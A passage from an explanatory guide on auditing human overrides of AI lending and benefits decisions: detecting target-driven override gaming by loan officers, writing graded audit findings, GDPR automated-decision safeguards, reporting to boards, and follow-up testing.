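| Wrong decisions after review | 430 | 550 |

The override rate has doubled, and customers are worse off.

Manufactured overrides often leave a pattern in the log. They may cluster in the last days of the reporting period, when officers realize they are short of a required minimum. Officers' override rates may also be too similar. Suppose 40 officers each handle 300 cases a quarter, must override at least 9, and average 10. Even if they all had the same underlying rate, chance would put only about 15 of them between 9 and 11 overrides, and real differences between officers would normally spread them out further. If 33 officers are in that range, they are probably overriding to meet the minimum.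 Officers who distrust the AI would more likely override throughout the quarter, on large loans as well as small ones.

Other measures can also be gamed, though less easily. The bank should report the catch rate only alongside the false override rate. Officers can learn to recognise planted errors if the auditor reuses them. Supervisors can raise the survival rate by approving every override, and officers can raise it by overriding only when they expect the supervisor to agree.

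Blind re-review is probably the hardest test to manipulate, because officers don't know which closed cases the auditor will draw, and the panel doesn't know whose decision it is judging. It is also the most expensive. A bank could report the override rate to its board without setting a target for it, and use a quarterly blind re-review to judge quality. If compliance wants an alarm for unusual rates, it can set one without disclosing it to officers, and read the files when it goes off.

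### Grading and writing a finding

Audit findings usually have five parts: the criterion (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause, the consequence, and the action management will take. According to Clark Schaefer Consulting, the IIA's standards define several of these terms, including criteria, condition and root cause.

The auditor also grades each finding, often as low, medium or high. For overrides, the grade should depend on how many people the fault harms, how badly, whether the organisation can put it right, and how long it would otherwise go unnoticed. A log that omits the AI system's version number might warrant a low grade. If the log omits every case from one branch, a medium grade is reasonable until the auditor knows whether anyone reviewed those cases. Overrides made to meet a target deserve a high grade, because applicants lose a safeguard while the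 board believes it works.

The overall opinion should not be an average of the grades, because an override helps an applicant only if the reviewer catches the error and the correction survives. If reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors and 60 per cent of their corrections survive, the process corrects only 39 per cent of the AI's errors (0.65 × 0.60). The process can therefore fail most of the applicants it should protect, even when each result looks fair separately.

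Here is a complete finding for the bank:

> **Loan officers change minor cases to meet a target and leave wrongful refusals in place.** Grade: high. *Criterion:* The lending policy requires an officer to read the applicant's file before confirming a refusal, and to change the recommendation if the evidence contradicts it. *Condition:* From July to September, officers overrode 400 of 12,000 recommendations (3.3 per cent), within the target range of 3 to 6 per cent. Loans under £1,000 made up 12 per cent of cases but 61 per cent of overrides. A panel reviewed 60 randomly chosen overrides blind and agreed with 24. A blind re-review of 200 of the 2,400 cases in which the AI recommended refusal found at least 28 wrongful refusals that officers had missed. Officers confirmed 960 refusals without opening the file, and their screen shows only the AI's score and stated reason. *Cause:* Compliance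 introduced the target in January and sends team leaders each officer's rate every week. In the six months before the target, loans under £1,000 made up 15 per cent of overrides. Officers in several branches described reminders to "get the number up". *Consequence:* Officers probably let through at least 340 wrongful refusals in the quarter (95 per cent interval: 240 to 470). The board received reports that the review was satisfactory. In internal audit's view, the 960 refusals had no meaningful human involvement, and applicants did not receive the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. *Action:* The head of compliance will withdraw the target by 15 January. From the same date, the head of lending will apply the safeguards for automated decisions to all refusals, until internal audit confirms that officers assess each one. Lenders who have not seen the AI's output will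 decide the 960 cases again by 31 March.

The estimate of 340 comes from applying the sample rate, 28 out of 200, to all 2,400 cases. The evidence for the cause comes mostly from dates and loan sizes, so the finding would still be supported even if managers disputed the interviews. The action also has to address that cause. A recommendation to "strengthen human oversight through further training" would leave the target in place, and officers would continue to meet it.

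### When the decision is in effect automated

Auditors do not decide points of law, but they can say that a claim of human involvement is hard to support when nobody could change the AI's output, or when nobody assessed the case before the decision took effect. The claim may also be hard to support when software restores the AI's output after an override. In the benefits office, for example, staff overrode the AI on 18 claims, but the monthly run replaced their decisions with the AI's.

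The auditor should draw this conclusion for a defined group of cases, not for the process as a whole, because the ICO's draft guidance applies the test to each decision. At the bank, the 960 refusals belong in such a group because officers saw no facts except the AI's own. Officers at least opened the file for the other refusals. Some of those reviews were poor, but the law is harder to apply when a reviewer reads the evidence and still defers to the AI.

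In the UK, the bank would then have to give these applicants the Article 22C safeguards. Under the EU's GDPR, it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If none applies, the bank must stop making the decisions this way or introduce real human review, even if it already offers an appeal.

The auditor can recommend applying the safeguards at once, even if managers want to wait for a regulator's view. In the UK, a bank that mistakenly treats a human decision as automated sends some extra letters and does extra reviews, but one that mistakenly treats an automated decision as human denies people their rights. Meanwhile, lawyers can consider what the bank owes to people it has already refused.

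### Reporting to the audit committee

Members of the audit committee, the part of the board that receives internal audit's reports, may know little about AI. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), a poll by a professional body for IT auditors and related specialists, only 38 per cent of respondents were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting on them. The report should therefore open with a plain answer, such as "Officers can overrule the AI, but they miss most wrongful refusals and lose bonus if they take the time to look." It should give the uncertainty with each estimate and list what the auditors could not test. Managers can correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors decide the conclusions. If managers choose to accept the risk, the head of audit should tell the committee.

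Staff who spoke to the auditors need protection, because managers will read the report and wonder who talked. Removing names is often not enough, since a quotation about a meeting that only four people attended narrows the source to those four. The auditor can instead write that officers in more than one branch described an instruction to leave low-scoring cases alone, and omit the date. If only one officer knew about an instruction, the auditor should look for evidence that anyone could have found, such as a sudden drop in overrides in the log, and build the finding on that.

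Before the interviews, the auditor should ask a lawyer whether speaking to internal audit counts as a protected disclosure under local whistleblowing law. Six months after the report, the auditor can compare the performance ratings, transfers and departures of the people interviewed with those of similar staff elsewhere. A cluster of poor ratings in one branch would be a reason to tell the committee's chair directly.

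### Follow-up testing

Internal auditors must confirm that management has carried out the agreed actions, and should track each one until they formally close it, according to IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025). *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountancy body ACCA, advises audit teams to agree a protocol with management for actions that managers have completed but auditors still need to test over a period. Most fixes to an override process need this testing because the bank can withdraw its target in a day, but officers may take months to change their habits, or may never change them.

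The auditor should repeat the original tests on new cases. Suppose a second blind re-review of 200 recommended refusals finds that officers missed 12 wrongful refusals, down from 28 in the first. That is a fall of 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14. If they had missed 20, the interval would include no change.

Even the fall to 12 does not prove that officers have improved, because the AI may be making fewer errors. In the first sample, officers missed at least 28 of 38 errors, or about 74 per cent. If the second sample contains only 16 errors, they missed 75 per cent. Applicants would then be better off, but the human review would be as weak as before, and the auditor should keep the finding open.

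### What surveys show about internal audit's work on AI

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that many audit functions have only begun to examine AI, though none of the figures below measures audits of overrides. In KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* (2026), 38 per cent of 47 audit leaders said they currently audit AI or machine learning. Even if those 47 were a random sample, the figure could be out by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Loupe reports a much higher figure, 77 per cent, but it counts plans, and some plans never become audits.

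For the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27 Interim Report*, 797 audit leaders and senior internal auditors in the UK and Europe assessed 16 risks. Digital disruption, which includes AI, ranked second for importance and severity but last for how maturely organisations manage it. It ranked 12th for the adequacy of audit coverage but first for increases in coverage. The IIA's *Risk in Focus*, based on more than 3,000 responses worldwide, similarly finds that the fastest-changing risks have some of the weakest governance and lowest audit coverage.

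Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. In the ISACA poll, 39 per cent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some of those organisations may have one, but a process that governance and security staff have not heard of is unlikely to work well in an emergency. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 26 per cent of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors after the errors reached the board or people outside the organisation. Workiva sells reporting software, so it benefits from concern about such errors.

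Organisations' own statements about their readiness are a poor substitute for tests. Schellman (2026), which sells AI certification, surveyed 525 US professionals and announced that 74 per cent believed they were ready for an AI audit but only 27 per cent were. *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the 27 per cent were those who called their governance programme fully mature, so this figure is also a self-assessment. A survey of 950 people by the accounting firm Grant Thornton seems to conflict with the 74 per cent figure. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78 per cent of executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and neither tested anyone's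 controls.

### The limits of internal audit

Internal auditors depend on managers for log extracts, a test copy of the software and time with staff. In the KPMG survey, 60 per cent of respondents reported problems with data access or quality, the most common barrier to using AI in audit work. KPMG recommends standing access, so that auditors don't have to negotiate it for each audit. If managers withhold something, the auditor should narrow the opinion accordingly. For example, an auditor who has not seen the bonus rules can't tell the committee that overriding carries no financial penalty.

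Many audit teams also lack expertise. Only 17 per cent of the Nordic audit leaders considered their function well prepared to audit emerging technologies. In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, a 2025 survey of 213 audit leaders commissioned by a software vendor, 28 per cent were confident in their team's ability to audit AI risks. Auditing overrides takes more knowledge of lending, statistics and interviewing than of machine learning, so an experienced lender from elsewhere may help a bank's auditors more than a data scientist would. They should not borrow an expert from the AI system's supplier.

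Auditors increasingly use AI themselves. In a May poll of 161 heads of internal audit by Gartner (2026), 93 per cent reported some use of AI in their function, but only 15 per cent had defined and organised uses for it. In a separate Gartner (2026) poll of 743 audit professionals, 30 per cent used AI for audit testing.

An audit tool can share the faults of the system under audit. Suppose an auditor has a language model search 2,000 refusals for files that contradict the AI's stated reason. If the model, like the bank's system, cannot read scanned contracts, it will report no conflict in the cases where the bank's system went wrong, and an auditor who accepts the result shows the same automation bias as the loan officers. The auditor can test for this by planting a few files with known conflicts in the batch and reading a random sample of the files the model passed. If any of these files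 contains a contract that the model missed, someone has to find and read every other scanned contract in the batch.
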